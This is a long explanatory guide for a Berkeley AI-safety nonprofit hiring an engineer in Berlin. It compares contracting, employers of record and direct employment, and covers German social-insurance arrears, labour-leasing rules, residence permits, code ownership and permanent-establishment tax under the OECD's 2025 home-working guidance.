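The total is about $72,000, or nearly a quarter of what the nonprofit paid her. It includes the employee's half of the pension and unemployment contributions, because an employer that failed to deduct that half can normally recover it only from her next three pay packets. The nonprofit can avoid the surcharge if it shows that it did not know about the debt and was not at fault, which would be hard to show if it had read about the risk and gone ahead.

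The nonprofit could owe more in arrears for a lower-paid researcher. At €70,000 a year, health and care insurance would be compulsory, and two years of arrears would come to about €60,000 before surcharges, compared with €43,000 for the engineer.

The amount owed will probably grow next year. In October, the German cabinet approved higher contribution ceilings for 2027, as n-tv reported in *Schwarz-Rot bittet Gutverdiener bei Sozialabgaben stärker zur Kasse* (2026). The pension ceiling would rise to €8,850 a month, according to *Sozialversicherung 2027* (2026). If the rates stay the same, this increase would add about €1,000 to each year's arrears. As of mid-November, the upper house still had to approve the new ceilings.

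None of this includes legal fees, holiday pay she could claim, or tax on the nonprofit itself if her work created a permanent establishment. The insurers can usually claim unpaid contributions from the past four years, or the past thirty if the employer withheld them deliberately. Deliberate withholding is also a crime, for which managers can be personally liable. The BDKV, which represents German concert promoters, complains that status rulings can lead to criminal proceedings as well as back payments (BDKV 2026). German authorities would find it harder to collect from a nonprofit in California than from one in Munich, but the debt could become a problem if the nonprofit later opened a German office.

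The nonprofit can avoid most of the arrears by asking for a ruling early. Either side can apply to the pension insurer, and until 30 June 2027 they can do so before the work begins. If they apply within a month of the start and the insurer finds that she is an employee, her employment can count from the date of the decision, provided she agrees and has had comparable health and pension cover in the meantime. BDKV objects that the procedure gives no reliable answer in advance, and a ruling is certain to help only if the work then happens as the two sides described it. It is still worth applying for a contract meant to last a year.

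Germany may change the test. A draft law from March 2026, which Table.Media published, proposed a new form of self-employment for cases the present criteria do not settle. Two ministries dropped that idea in October in favour of a "further route" into self-employment, according to VGSD's *Statusfeststellungsverfahren*. They have agreed only on key points so far, so the nonprofit should plan around the existing test.

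### Whether her residence permit allows it

German permits for skilled employees, including the EU Blue Card, do not automatically cover self-employment, so the engineer should check the wording on her card and any supplementary sheet.

The immigration office can allow her some self-employment while she keeps her job. That might cover a small weekend project for the nonprofit, if her employer agrees. It would not cover full-time contracting, because her right to stay depends on the job she would be giving up. To contract full-time, she would need a residence permit for freelance work, which the office can refuse. If she applied with one full-time contract under a manager in Berkeley, the authorities would also see why she looks like an employee.

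Permanent residence may be a better option if she has been in Germany for a while. Blue Card holders can usually get it after 27 months of qualified work, or 21 months with intermediate German, and permanent residents may be self-employed. This would solve her immigration problem but would not change the misclassification risk.

If she started without permission, she could be fined and have trouble renewing her permit. The insurers could also charge the nonprofit three months of contributions, even if nobody kept records, because German law presumes that the employment lasted that long when a foreigner had no right to do the job.

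### When a contract or a grant makes sense

Contracting works well for a short project with a clear result, done by someone who has other clients and decides how to do the work. A good example is a security specialist who spends six weeks looking for flaws in the nonprofit's test software, using her own equipment, for a fixed price. She can refuse the next project, and she loses money if this one takes longer than planned. The nonprofit should still pay for local advice. Boston University's *Hiring Abroad* warns departments that even modest hiring abroad, including hiring consultants, often requires an expert on the country involved.

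A contract may also be the only way to pay a good researcher in a country that no EOR serves. The nonprofit could reasonably accept some risk in that case, but it should set money aside for arrears and tell her which protections she will lack. If a project turns into a permanent job, the nonprofit would usually fix the problem by employing her through an EOR.

Reclassification as an employee can cost a contractor money. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2019 that when a freelancer establishes that she was really an employee, the client can reclaim part of her fees if an employee's salary would have been lower.

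A personal research grant suits a researcher who wants to pursue her own idea. She proposes the project, and the funder decides whether to support it. She usually has to write a report at the end, but the funder does not direct her work, and she normally keeps the rights to what she produces. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI, has paid many individual safety researchers this way. The IRS treats a grant to a nonresident for work outside the US as foreign income, even if the funder is American.

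A grant comes with no health insurance, pension or paid leave, and Germany exempts only some research grants from income tax. A grant also would not replace the job that the engineer's permit depends on, and it does not suit the nonprofit, which wants software built to its own requirements. If a manager in Berkeley set her tasks each week, the German authorities could treat her as an employee even if the nonprofit called the money a grant.

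## Employing a researcher through an employer of record

An employer of record (EOR) removes the main danger of contracting, because the engineer is an employee from her first day. The nonprofit in Berkeley can give her tasks, a laptop and a manager without pretending she is self-employed. But Germany treats this as labour leasing, in which one company employs a person to work under another's direction. That limits how long the arrangement can last, and her residence permit may not allow it at all.

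### From the service agreement to dismissal

The nonprofit first signs a service agreement with the EOR that sets the fee, the notice each side must give, who owns the engineer's work and who pays for a dismissal. The EOR then writes a German employment contract with the salary, hours and duties that she and the nonprofit have agreed on. The contract must also name the authority that licensed the EOR and state what the EOR will pay her when she has no client, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Merkblatt für Leiharbeitnehmerinnen und Leiharbeitnehmer* (2026), a leaflet from the federal employment agency. The EOR must give her this leaflet, and must provide it in her native language if she asks.

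She then sends the EOR her tax number, health insurance details and residence permit. Remote's January 2025 price page, *Fair and transparent pricing to help you grow*, gave an average onboarding time of two to three days. The engineer can expect to wait much longer, because she has to work out her notice and may need an answer from the immigration office.

Each month the nonprofit pays the EOR's invoice, and the EOR uses the money to run her payroll. Some providers bill an estimate and correct it later. WorkMotion, for example, issues a credit note if the real cost was lower and adds the difference if it was higher.

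A manager in Berkeley directs the researcher's daily work, but the EOR makes the formal decisions about her employment, including those on poor performance, misconduct and termination, according to Taylor Wessing's *10 pitfalls when using an EOR in Germany* (2025). If her manager wants to give her a formal warning, he has to ask the EOR to issue it.

To dismiss a researcher in Germany, the EOR must give her notice on paper with a handwritten signature. Once she has worked there for six months, an employer with more than ten staff in Germany also needs a legally valid reason to dismiss her. A large EOR is over that limit, even if she is the nonprofit's only worker in Germany. Losing one client may not be reason enough, because the EOR may first have to look for another placement for her.

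Many such cases end in a settlement at the client's expense. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Working without borders* (2026) that an EOR will often want to control the process and then recover the full cost, including any extra payment it made to get the employee to sign. The nonprofit should therefore insist on approving any settlement offer before the EOR makes it. It should also ask how much notice the EOR needs before a dismissal. In Australia, Deel wants at least 30 days' notice before a client dismisses someone for cause, except in documented cases of gross misconduct.

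Professional employer organisations (PEOs) sell a similar service, and people often use the two names interchangeably. A PEO usually shares the employer's duties with a client that already has a legal presence in the country, as Mishcon de Reya explains. The nonprofit could use one for its American staff but not for the engineer, because it has no legal presence in Germany and, according to Taylor Wessing, German law does not recognise this kind of shared employment.

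### What one month costs

EOR fees seem fairly easy to compare. Deel's *Pricing* lists a starting price of $599 per employee per month, with no long-term commitment. Remote's *Transparent pricing, from day one* lists the same starting price, but for annual contracts. Oyster's *Transparent pricing* lists $699, with discounts for annual billing and for certified nonprofits. Other EORs charge a percentage of salary. At 10%, the fee for the engineer would cost the nonprofit $15,000 a year, about twice the flat price, so a flat fee is cheaper for well-paid staff.

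Her $150,000 salary comes to $12,500 a month, or €10,870 at $1.15 to the euro. The table uses Germany's 2026 contribution rates and ceilings and assumes the exchange rate on the invoice is 1% worse than the market rate.

| Item | Basis | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gross salary | €10,870 | 12,500 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 9.3% of €8,450 | 904 |
| Employer's unemployment contribution and insolvency levy | 1.45% of €8,450 | 141 |
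| Employer's share of health and care insurance | €613, the maximum | 705 |
| Maternity levy and accident insurance | €100, assumed | 115 |
| **Cost of employing her** | | **14,365** |
| EOR fee | Deel's or Remote's starting price | 599 |
| Currency cost | 1% of the cost of employing her | 144 |
| **Monthly total** | | **15,108** |
| Refundable deposit, first month only | One month's employment cost | 14,365 |

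The nonprofit would pay $29,473 in the first month and about $181,000 over a full year, not counting the deposit. The yearly total is 21% more than her salary, and most of the difference is German social insurance, which any employer would owe. The fee adds less than 5%. If the higher ceilings planned for 2027 become law, the pension and unemployment contributions will rise by about $50 a month.

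The nonprofit and the engineer need to agree on whether "$150,000" is her salary or the nonprofit's whole budget for employing her. If it is the whole budget, her gross pay falls to about €103,000, or $119,000, and she would be right to feel misled if she found this out from her contract.

An American client normally pays no German value-added tax on an EOR's invoice, but a German charity could be charged 19% on the whole amount, including the salary, and might not be able to reclaim it.

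Deposits vary more than fees do. Remote says on its price page that it charges no standard deposit but may ask for a refundable reserve "in certain circumstances". But Remote's *Reserve Payments*, a support page, describes a reserve as a required part of onboarding. The reserve is typically one month of employment cost, though a credit review can reduce or waive it. Remote does not start onboarding until it receives the money. The nonprofit should get the reserve amount in writing before it promises the engineer a start date.

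Oyster's *When is the refundable deposit returned?* also puts the deposit at one month's cost, which the client usually gets back as a credit about 60 days after the employee leaves. Borderless' *What is the deposit?* puts it at one and a half months' cost for clients who pay by automatic bank debit and three months' for those who pay by wire. For the engineer, that would be about $22,000 or $45,000. A nonprofit eventually gets this money back but cannot spend it on research in the meantime.

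The currency cost is harder to predict. Oyster charges for conversion only if the client pays in a currency other than the contract's. Remote fixes its own exchange rate for each monthly cycle and shows it on the invoice before payment, so the nonprofit can compare it with that day's market rate. A 1% difference costs the nonprofit about $1,700 a year, nearly a quarter of the annual EOR fee.

### Where the law restricts EORs

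Under Germany's *Arbeitnehmerüberlassungsgesetz (AÜG)*, reproduced by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, a worker counts as leased if she is part of the client's work organisation and follows its instructions, whatever the EOR calls its service. An engineer with a manager in Berkeley closely fits that description. Taylor Wessing warns that some EORs do not know the German rules or believe they only run payroll.

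The client's location doesn't exempt the arrangement from German law either. The licensing duty covers leasing within Germany, into Germany and out of it, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Fachliche Weisungen Arbeitnehmerüberlassungsgesetz (AÜG)* (2019), an older edition of the agency's guidance for its own staff. In October 2024 the agency decided that a German company needed a licensed EOR even for someone who worked for it online from abroad, but it reversed this a year later, according to KPMG Law's *Employer of Record now not subject to authorization after all* (2025). A safety nonprofit in Berlin could therefore hire an engineer in India through an EOR that has no German licence, but the EOR would need one if she came to Berlin to work for even one day.

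That change does not help the engineer, who lives in Berlin. The agency updated its guidance again, effective July 2026, but the changes listed in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202606008 vom 11.06.2026* (2026) mostly concern automation, inspections, recent case law and clarifications.

Her EOR therefore needs a German leasing licence. The agency refuses a licence if the business would operate from outside the European Economic Area, so an American or British company cannot supply her directly. The agency publishes a list of licence holders online and updates it daily, and the nonprofit should check that its EOR is listed before signing. If the EOR has no licence, both it and the nonprofit risk a fine of up to €30,000 per violation.

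Before she starts, the contract between the EOR and the nonprofit must also expressly call the arrangement labour leasing, and both organisations must identify her as the worker. A standard international service agreement may not meet either requirement.

A worker can stay with the same client for no more than 18 months in a row. If the engineer started on 1 February 2027, she would have to stop by 31 July 2028. Moving her to another EOR does not reset the limit unless more than three months pass between the two placements. Some industries' collective agreements allow longer, but a nonprofit in California is unlikely to benefit from one.

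Eighteen months is long enough to wait for one H-1B draw but not quite for two. If she wasn't selected until March 2028, her visa would start in October 2028, two months after the placement had to end.

The nonprofit can employ her directly when the placement ends. The EOR is not allowed to prevent this, but it can charge a reasonable placement fee, which the service agreement should set in advance. After six months she can ask the nonprofit in writing to employ her directly, and it must reply with reasons within a month. Mishcon de Reya recommends allowing at least three to six months to plan such a move, so the nonprofit should start planning by early 2028.

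Switzerland is stricter about where the EOR is based. Article 12 of the Swiss law on recruitment and staff leasing prohibits leasing workers from abroad into Switzerland, so a foreign EOR cannot employ a researcher in Zurich from its own country. It needs a Swiss company with a cantonal licence, and that company also needs a federal licence if it leases staff abroad. A safety group that finds someone in Zurich should first ask the EOR for the name of that company.

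The United Kingdom is one of the easier countries for hiring through an EOR. It has not required a general licence for employment agencies since 1995, and it sets no maximum length for a placement. After 12 weeks, a worker whose placement counts as temporary gains a right to the same basic pay as comparable staff. The main obstacle is immigration, because Home Office rules do not let a company sponsor a foreign worker just to fill an ongoing job at another organisation. Hiring through an EOR is therefore simple only for researchers who do not need a sponsored visa, such as British citizens.

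Mishcon de Reya also says that China does not recognise the usual EOR model and that India restricts foreign employers without a proper establishment there. India was the engineer's fallback if her German permit failed, so the nonprofit would need advice on Indian law before relying on that option.

### Which company is the employer

An EOR that advertises service in 130 countries may not own a company in all of them. Where it does, that company signs the researcher's employment contract and runs her payroll. Elsewhere the EOR may subcontract to a local partner, which then employs the researcher while the nonprofit deals only with the EOR.

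Subcontracting often works, but it puts another company between the researcher and the organization they work for. A question about sick pay goes from Berkeley to the EOR, from the EOR to the partner, and back again. The rights to the researcher's code must pass through one more contract. If the EOR and its partner fall out, the researcher may have to change employer in the middle of a project.

This structure may be illegal in Germany. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the law forbids chain leasing, in which a company leases a worker and then passes her on to another client, because only her actual employer may lease her out. The fine can again reach €30,000. It would be chain leasing if a German partner employed the engineer and leased her to an American EOR, which then leased her to the nonprofit.

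An EOR's German subsidiary does not solve the problem if the nonprofit's only contract is with the EOR's American parent. The exemption for leasing within a corporate group does not cover people whom a company hires in order to lease them out, as an EOR does. The safest arrangement is for the German company that employs the engineer to hold the licence and sign the leasing contract directly with the nonprofit. The EOR's salesperson should be able to confirm this in one email, and a vague reply is a reason to try another provider.

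### Whether her work permit allows it

People from outside the European Economic Area need a residence title to work in Germany and, unless an exemption applies, the consent of the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), as its *Merkblatt 7* explains. Section 40 of Germany's Residence Act, which EOR advertisements seldom mention, requires the agency to refuse consent if the foreigner wants to work as a leased worker. Officials cannot make an exception for a rare skill or a high salary.

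Whether the engineer can work through an EOR depends on whether her new job needs the agency's consent. If she has an ordinary skilled-worker permit and arrived recently, it probably does, in which case she cannot.

An EU Blue Card may let her avoid the ban. The card does not require the agency's consent if the salary is above the general threshold (€50,700 in 2026), and she would earn about €130,000, so the ban should not apply. Permanent residents do not need consent either, nor do most people who have worked in insured employment in Germany for two years or lived there legally for three.

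If she has held her Blue Card for less than a year, the immigration office can still suspend a change of job for 30 days while it checks the conditions, and it can refuse the change. She should ask the office about the arrangement before she resigns, describe it as labour leasing, and get the answer in writing. An answer about "a job with a German company" would be of little use if the office later learned that she worked for a client in California.

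Mishcon de Reya points out that EORs are not immigration advisers and that some countries restrict or prohibit them from sponsoring work permits. Oyster and other providers offer help with visa applications, but only the authorities can tell the engineer whether her permit covers the job. Someone who leases out a foreign worker without a licence can go to prison for up to three years if the worker also lacks permission to work.

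Suppose she starts with the EOR and the nonprofit runs out of money a year later. The nonprofit ends the service agreement, but the EOR is still her employer and must keep paying her even if it has nowhere to place her. It will normally try to pass the cost of her notice period on to the nonprofit. Her residence permit stays valid when the nonprofit leaves, but the immigration office can shorten it once her job with the EOR ends.

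She has to tell the office within two weeks of learning that her job will end early. EU rules generally give a Blue Card holder three months of unemployment to find new work, or six if she has held the card for at least two years. Someone with another permit may have less certainty.

The nonprofit could reduce this risk by agreeing to a longer notice period. German law requires employers to give about four weeks' notice in the first two years, and three months would give her a reasonable chance to find another job. Remote asks for a bigger reserve if the contractual notice is longer than the legal minimum. The nonprofit would have to deposit about $29,000 more for two extra months, but it would get the money back if it never needed it. That seems fair, since her residence would depend on a grant-funded job.

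If she cannot work through an EOR, the nonprofit can employ her directly. Taylor Wessing notes that foreign organizations can hire staff in Germany without a German company. The nonprofit would register as an employer and pay a German payroll provider to deduct tax and contributions, which the firm considers a marginal cost. The leasing ban and the 18-month limit would not apply. But the immigration office would have to accept an employer with no German address, so she should also ask about that before resigning.

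For a permanent post, direct employment now looks better than an EOR if the office agrees. An EOR still makes sense if the nonprofit needs the engineer quickly, her permit allows it and she expects to move to Berkeley within 18 months.

### Who owns the code and keeps the secrets

When the engineer writes software for the nonprofit, German law gives the economic rights to her employer, the EOR. The nonprofit gets them only if the service agreement transfers them. Mishcon de Reya advises clients to have matching clauses in the service agreement and the employment contract, so that the rights transfer automatically. If the agreement transfers them only after the nonprofit has paid the invoice, a billing dispute could stop it from publishing its own test software.

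If she invents something patentable during the placement, German law on employee inventions treats the nonprofit as her employer, so it can claim the invention without going through the EOR. It would also owe her reasonable compensation. Most evaluation software is ordinary code rather than a patentable invention, so the nonprofit still needs the two contracts for it.

Taylor Wessing recommends a further agreement between the worker and the client, because the employment contract binds only the worker and the EOR. The researcher could sign it on the same day as her employment contract. The agreement should grant the nonprofit any rights that the other contracts miss and bind her to confidentiality.

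That duty is particularly important when the nonprofit tests unreleased models. If a lab's confidentiality agreement covers only the nonprofit's own employees, the nonprofit should ask the lab to add leased workers by name or by category. The nonprofit has no reason to give the EOR access to her research files. The EOR does need her personal data for payroll, so the service agreement should also include data protection terms.

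A non-compete clause in her contract is usually a bad idea. In Germany, the employer has to pay her while the restriction lasts, normally at least half of her former pay. Remote's example is a 12-month restriction at 50% of salary, which adds six months' salary to the reserve. For the engineer, that would be about $75,000. A nonprofit that wants more people working on AI safety also has little reason to keep her out of the field for a year.

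### Pay, benefits and equity

The engineer will compare her terms with those of her colleagues in Berkeley. They may have dental cover and an American retirement plan, while she has German public insurance and at least four weeks of paid leave by law. Neither package is plainly better. Problems usually arise when the client offers only the EOR's standard benefits and never explains the differences.

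In Germany, the EOR must by law give a leased worker at least the pay and main working conditions of a comparable employee at the client. A collective agreement can allow lower pay for the first nine months, and longer if pay then rises in stages. After that, the researcher's pay could be compared with a Berkeley salary. If the nonprofit paid an engineer in California $200,000 and the researcher $150,000 for the same work, the researcher might claim the $50,000 difference each year.

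A German court may not compare her pay with that of people in California, where living costs and social insurance are so different. But she can ask the nonprofit what comparable employees earn, and the nonprofit normally has to tell the EOR too. A nonprofit that pays by location should get German legal advice on this before it sets her salary.

Equity is more of a problem for companies than for charities. A frontier lab that hired someone through an EOR would grant the shares or options itself, and the EOR would handle the tax on them. Remote, an EOR, has advertised help with tax withholding and reporting for equity. German tax relief lets some employees of young companies postpone tax on shares, but usually only if the employer or a company in its group issues them. A researcher in Germany who works for a lab through an EOR may therefore owe tax on shares she cannot yet sell.

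### When the client becomes the employer

If the EOR has no licence, the contract doesn't mention labour leasing, or the placement runs past 18 months, German law automatically makes the client, here the Berkeley nonprofit, the engineer's employer, at no less than the salary she agreed with the EOR. She has one month to choose to stay with the EOR instead, and must first take a written declaration to the employment agency in person. Even if she stays, the EOR must end the illegal placement.

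This costs less than having a contractor reclassified after two years, because the EOR has normally been paying the researcher's contributions. The nonprofit would still have a German employee but no German payroll, and it might be fined. She might also have a residence permit issued for a job with a different employer. A calendar reminder for the end of month 12 would prevent the most avoidable cases.

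Elsewhere the outcome depends on the country. British courts are reluctant to find a contract between a worker and the agency's client. In *James v Greenwich Council* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal should find one only if the two sides' behaviour can't be explained without it. A properly documented EOR arrangement in London is therefore fairly safe for the client, even if it lasts for years.

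The nonprofit can also lose money on a legal placement, because it is liable for the engineer's social contributions if the EOR fails to pay them, as the Bundesagentur für Arbeit tells leased workers. Her pension and unemployment insurance and the insolvency levy come to about €21,600 a year, which the nonprofit would then be paying for the second time. To check that the contributions are up to date, it can ask the EOR for regular certificates from the health insurer that collects them.

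Using an EOR does not rule out German tax on the nonprofit itself either.

### How Epoch AI and Rethink Priorities employ people

In 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, advertised for someone to manage its relationships with professional employer organizations (PEOs) and employers of record (EORs), track contracts and compliance in each country, and handle visa sponsorship, according to Dynamite Jobs' *People Operations Associate / Manager*. When Epoch AI looked for a head of people, it listed experience with international employment through PEOs and EORs as useful.

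An EOR takes over payroll but leaves the client plenty of other work. Epoch offered $95,000 to $139,000 for the more junior version of the operations job. A nonprofit with one person in Berlin does not need to hire anyone to do this work, but an existing staff member will have to learn what the EOR does and follow up with it when something goes wrong.

Epoch usually writes contracts and pays people in their local currency, converting salaries at the average exchange rate of the past year. This protects researchers' pay from currency swings and moves the risk to Epoch. The Berkeley nonprofit would take on the same risk if it wrote the contract in euros. If the euro rose from $1.15 to $1.25, the engineer's salary would cost the nonprofit about $13,000 more a year. Rethink Priorities has used a five-year average for some currencies, which changes more slowly but can drift further from the current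 rate.

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit incorporated in the US, has fully remote staff in 15 countries. According to its *Researcher, Worldview Investigations Team*, it can legally hire in many countries and may, in certain cases, sponsor a US or UK visa and help with relocation. An applicant should ask which company would employ her where she lives, because this affects her permit and her protection from dismissal.

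Rethink Priorities also acts as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that legally houses other projects and employs their staff. One of these projects is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025) describes the terms for IAPS staff, which include health insurance and supplementary benefits specific to each country. Staff get at least the full parental leave that local law requires. Where the law offers less, Rethink Priorities provides up to four to nine months, partly paid. This is a sensible way to deal with unequal benefits, because it gives staff a common minimum wherever they live.

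Epoch AI once had similar support from Rethink Priorities, which paid for its staff's health, disability and life insurance, according to an undated list of Epoch's US benefits. By 2026 Epoch was recruiting its own people to run these arrangements. A new research group could likewise rely on a sponsor while it is small, then build its own team once it hires in several countries. The sponsor usually keeps a share of the group's income in return.

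The Berkeley nonprofit could not solve its German problem by asking a sponsor to employ the engineer. The nonprofit is a separate organisation and would be directing somebody else's employee, whereas IAPS staff work on a project that is legally part of their employer. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit says the German leasing rules apply whether or not the employer seeks a profit, so a charity that regularly supplied staff this way would normally need a licence too.

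## Taxes an organisation can owe on staff and research abroad

The nonprofit could also owe tax in Germany. If the engineer's work creates a permanent establishment there, Germany can tax the nonprofit's profits, whether she is a contractor, works through an EOR or is on the nonprofit's payroll.

### Two ways to create a permanent establishment

Most tax treaties follow a template from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD also publishes a commentary explaining each article. The US-Germany treaty follows the template fairly closely. Under the template, a remote worker can create a permanent establishment in two main ways.

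One way an organisation can come to owe tax abroad is by having a fixed place of business there, such as an office where it carries on its work over a long period. It is hard to decide whether a remote employee's home counts, because the employer's business goes on there but the employer has no key and no other employee can use the desk. *Unpacking Home Office Permanent Establishment Guidance* (2026) examines this problem.

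An organisation can also have a permanent establishment through a person who habitually concludes contracts for it, even if that person has no office. For example, a sales representative who signs deals in hotel lobbies across Germany can create one for an American company. A broker who acts for many clients as part of his own business normally does not.

The OECD published guidance on home working in November 2025, but it covers only fixed places of business. According to an article on Mondaq, employers have to check the contract rule separately.

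### How the OECD tests a home office

The old commentary asked whether the employer had required the person to work from home, for example by not providing an office when the job clearly needed one. The engineer's case would have been hard to decide because the nonprofit has no German office to offer her.

The new test, in the commentary that the OECD (2025) adopted on 18 November 2025, starts with whether the place of work is permanent enough to count as fixed. A home where someone works throughout the year is fixed, but a flat that an employee rents abroad after a holiday and works in for three months is not.

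If the person spends less than 50% of her total working time for the organisation at that home, over any twelve-month period that starts or ends in the tax year, the home generally does not count as the organisation's place of business. The OECD expects few exceptions. Her actual working pattern matters more than her contract, so a clause limiting her to two days a week at home makes little difference if she works there for four.

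At 50% or more, the tax office has to look at all the circumstances, and above all at whether the organisation has a commercial reason for her to be in that country. It has one if her physical presence there helps it to carry on its business. The OECD's examples include:

- meeting customers or finding new ones
- managing suppliers
- working with other businesses or with the organisation's own staff
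- regular meetings with university researchers whose work is relevant
- serving customers in other time zones in real time

None of these counts if it is only occasional. In one of the OECD's examples, an employee works from home 60% of the time, serves clients remotely and visits one of them for a day each quarter. His home is not a permanent establishment. Another employee, who works from home 80% of the time and regularly visits local clients to provide services, does create one.

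Without a commercial reason, the home is not the organisation's place of business unless other facts suggest it is. An exception also covers work that is only preparatory or auxiliary, such as collecting information for the head office. It would not help much here, because building tests for AI models is the nonprofit's main activity.

### Why the engineer probably passes

Even with a five-day retreat in Berkeley, the engineer would spend 98% of her working time in Berlin. That is far over the 50% benchmark, so the answer depends on why she is in Berlin.

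The OECD says there is no commercial reason where an organisation allows home working "solely to obtain or retain the services of that individual". The engineer's case fits this, because her work would be exactly the same if she moved to Lisbon next year. Saving money on office space doesn't count as a commercial reason either.

The word "solely" matters, though, because an organisation can have several reasons for an arrangement, and under the OECD's text one commercial reason is enough. The nonprofit could easily acquire one without noticing. If she started a joint project with a Berlin university and met its researchers every week, or began visiting a German AI company whose models the nonprofit tests, her presence in Germany would itself be useful to the nonprofit. Going to an occasional seminar would not change much.

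Her working hours could cause a similar problem. The OECD finds a permanent establishment where an employee's location lets her serve customers in other time zones around the clock, though it does not treat a time difference alone as a commercial reason. If the nonprofit sold overnight support to Californian labs and relied on her to provide it, her situation would closely resemble that employee's.

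When the nonprofit hires her, it should write a short note explaining why she works from Berlin and keep it with the job advertisement and any visa correspondence. An advertisement open to people in Berkeley is good evidence, but one that asked for someone "to build our European network" would be hard to explain. She should also keep a daily record of where she works.

### A manager, a fundraiser and a shared room

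A senior manager in Berlin creates more tax risk than an engineer. The OECD does not apply its usual questions to the only or primary person who carries on an organisation's business, such as a consultant who runs her own firm from home. A manager who leads five of the nonprofit's 30 staff is not that person, but its executive director might be. German law also treats the place where an organisation's top management decisions are made as a permanent establishment. If the director ran the nonprofit from her flat in Berlin, Germany could also treat the nonprofit as a German resident for tax.

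A fundraiser can create both problems. His weekly meetings with German donors give the nonprofit a commercial reason to have him in Germany. If he also signs grant agreements that commit the nonprofit to do research in return for the money, he may meet the contract test, even if he spends only 40% of his time in Germany and easily passes the home-working test.

The treaty determines how much the fundraiser may do before the contract rule applies. Since 2017, the OECD's template has also covered someone who plays the main role in getting contracts agreed, if the organisation then routinely approves them without material changes. Germany and the US reserve the right to use the older, narrower rule, which covers people who have and use the authority to conclude contracts in the organisation's name. Under the older rule, it helps a great deal if the director in Berkeley negotiates the terms and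 signs. In a country that uses the newer rule, the contract rule may still apply if the director only signs a deal the fundraiser has already settled.

He would also have to do this habitually, and nobody can say exactly how often that is. The OECD had planned to look at the word "habitually", according to Baker McKenzie's *OECD issues 2025 update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025), but the new home-working guidance doesn't give a number for how often counts. The simplest precaution is to have someone in Berkeley negotiate and sign every agreement.

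Now suppose the nonprofit hires two more engineers in Berlin and rents a room for all three. The home-working guidance no longer applies, because it covers only places other than the organisation's own premises. The nonprofit should assume that its new office is a permanent establishment. If the three rented the room themselves, the result would be less certain. But working together would be an obvious reason for them to be in the same city, which would increase the risk of a permanent establishment, and the risk would be higher still if the nonprofit reimbursed their rent.

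### What an EOR changes

An EOR lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The nonprofit needs no lease or payroll account in Germany, and the EOR pays tax there on its own profit. If the arrangement also keeps the engineer from negotiating or signing contracts, a tax office has little reason to examine the nonprofit.

If a tax office does look into the arrangement, it can ask the same questions as before. The OECD's guidance covers any individual working for the organisation and mentions employees only as an example. The engineer takes her tasks from Berkeley and builds the nonprofit's software, so her work is part of its business whoever issues her payslip. The service agreement should state that she cannot sign anything for the nonprofit, and her manager has to respect that in practice.

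A truly independent contractor creates less tax risk for the nonprofit, because the business she runs from home is her own. If she works like an employee, she creates no less tax risk than an employee would, and the nonprofit also has a misclassification problem.

### Countries that see it differently

Only the treaty and a country's own tax law bind its tax office. The OECD's commentary is guidance on how to read the treaty, and countries can record where they disagree, as several did in 2025.

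| Country | Position on the home-working guidance |
|---|---|
| India | Rejects the time benchmark and the commercial-reason test; a home can count as the organisation's place of business |
| Nigeria | Treats saving money on an office as a commercial reason if the activity lasts more than six months |
| Israel | May look at whether the work is "core" to the business, and at whether several staff there form a meaningful group |
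| Malaysia | Wants to negotiate the percentage in each treaty |
| Czech Republic | Reserves its position on the new criteria |
| Chile | Does not accept all of the guidance |

India's position matters most to the Berkeley nonprofit because India is the engineer's fallback. If she did the same job from a flat in Bangalore, an Indian tax office could treat the flat as the nonprofit's place of business, whatever her reason for being there. Israel might treat a flat in Tel Aviv the same way, because her work is core to the nonprofit.

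Germany recorded no objection to the home-working guidance, and its own rules are more generous. In February 2024, the German finance ministry told tax offices that an employee's home office does not normally create a permanent establishment, even if the employer pays for the equipment and provides no other workplace.

The OECD's 2025 commentary may not apply to an older treaty. EY's *OECD 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025) notes that this depends on how each country interprets its treaties. The treaty between the US and Germany dates from 1989, with changes in 2006, and German courts have tended to rely on the commentary that existed when a treaty was signed. But a treaty only limits the taxes that a country's own law imposes. If the engineer's flat isn't a permanent establishment under German law, Germany can't use it to tax the organisation, even if the treaty would allow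 it.

### What a finding would cost a nonprofit

If the German tax office disagrees and finds a permanent establishment, Germany could tax the profit from the Berlin work, but not the nonprofit's whole income. The usual method is to treat the Berlin operation as a separate business and estimate the profit it would have made by selling its work to Berkeley. The Berlin operation can therefore have a taxable profit on paper even if the nonprofit as a whole has never made one.

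For an engineer who writes software to order, a tax office might calculate the taxable profit as a percentage of the cost of employing her. Her salary and the employer's contributions come to about $172,000 a year. A 5% margin would give a profit of about $8,600, on which the tax would be about $2,600 a year at Berlin's combined corporate rate of roughly 30%. At a 10% margin, the tax would be about $5,200 a year. Over two years, the nonprofit would owe about $5,200 at the lower margin, compared with about $72,000 if she had been a misclassified contractor for the same period. The accountant's fees for filing the returns might well be higher than the tax.

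PwC's *OECD 2025 update* (2025) notes that a permanent establishment can also oblige an employer to withhold wage tax and can change the employee's own tax. The engineer's own tax would barely change, because she lives in Berlin and owes German tax on her salary anyway. If an EOR has withheld wage tax each month, the nonprofit should have no more of it to pay. If the nonprofit employs her directly and has left her to pay her own income tax, it could be liable for any she has not paid.

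A local permanent establishment could also make colleagues who visit from Berkeley liable for local income tax. Tax treaties normally exempt employees on short visits, but not if the establishment bears the cost of their pay.

### Whether US charitable status counts abroad

A German tax office does not have to accept the nonprofit's IRS tax exemption. Germany's own charity exemption covers some organisations from other European countries but not American ones.

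The tax treaty partly fills this gap. Article 27 exempts a US charity's income from German tax on two conditions: the IRS must exempt the income, and Germany would have to exempt it too if the charity were German and did all its work there. The second condition is harder to meet because German law has detailed rules on what a charity's constitution must contain, including where its assets go if it closes, and a Californian nonprofit's documents may not meet them. Fees that labs pay for testing could also count as business income, which a German charity might have to pay tax on.

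A nonprofit that is funded by grants and publishes its research has a decent argument for tax exemption, but it would still have to make that argument to the tax office, with translated documents. The exemption would not cover payroll contributions, which charities owe like any other employer.

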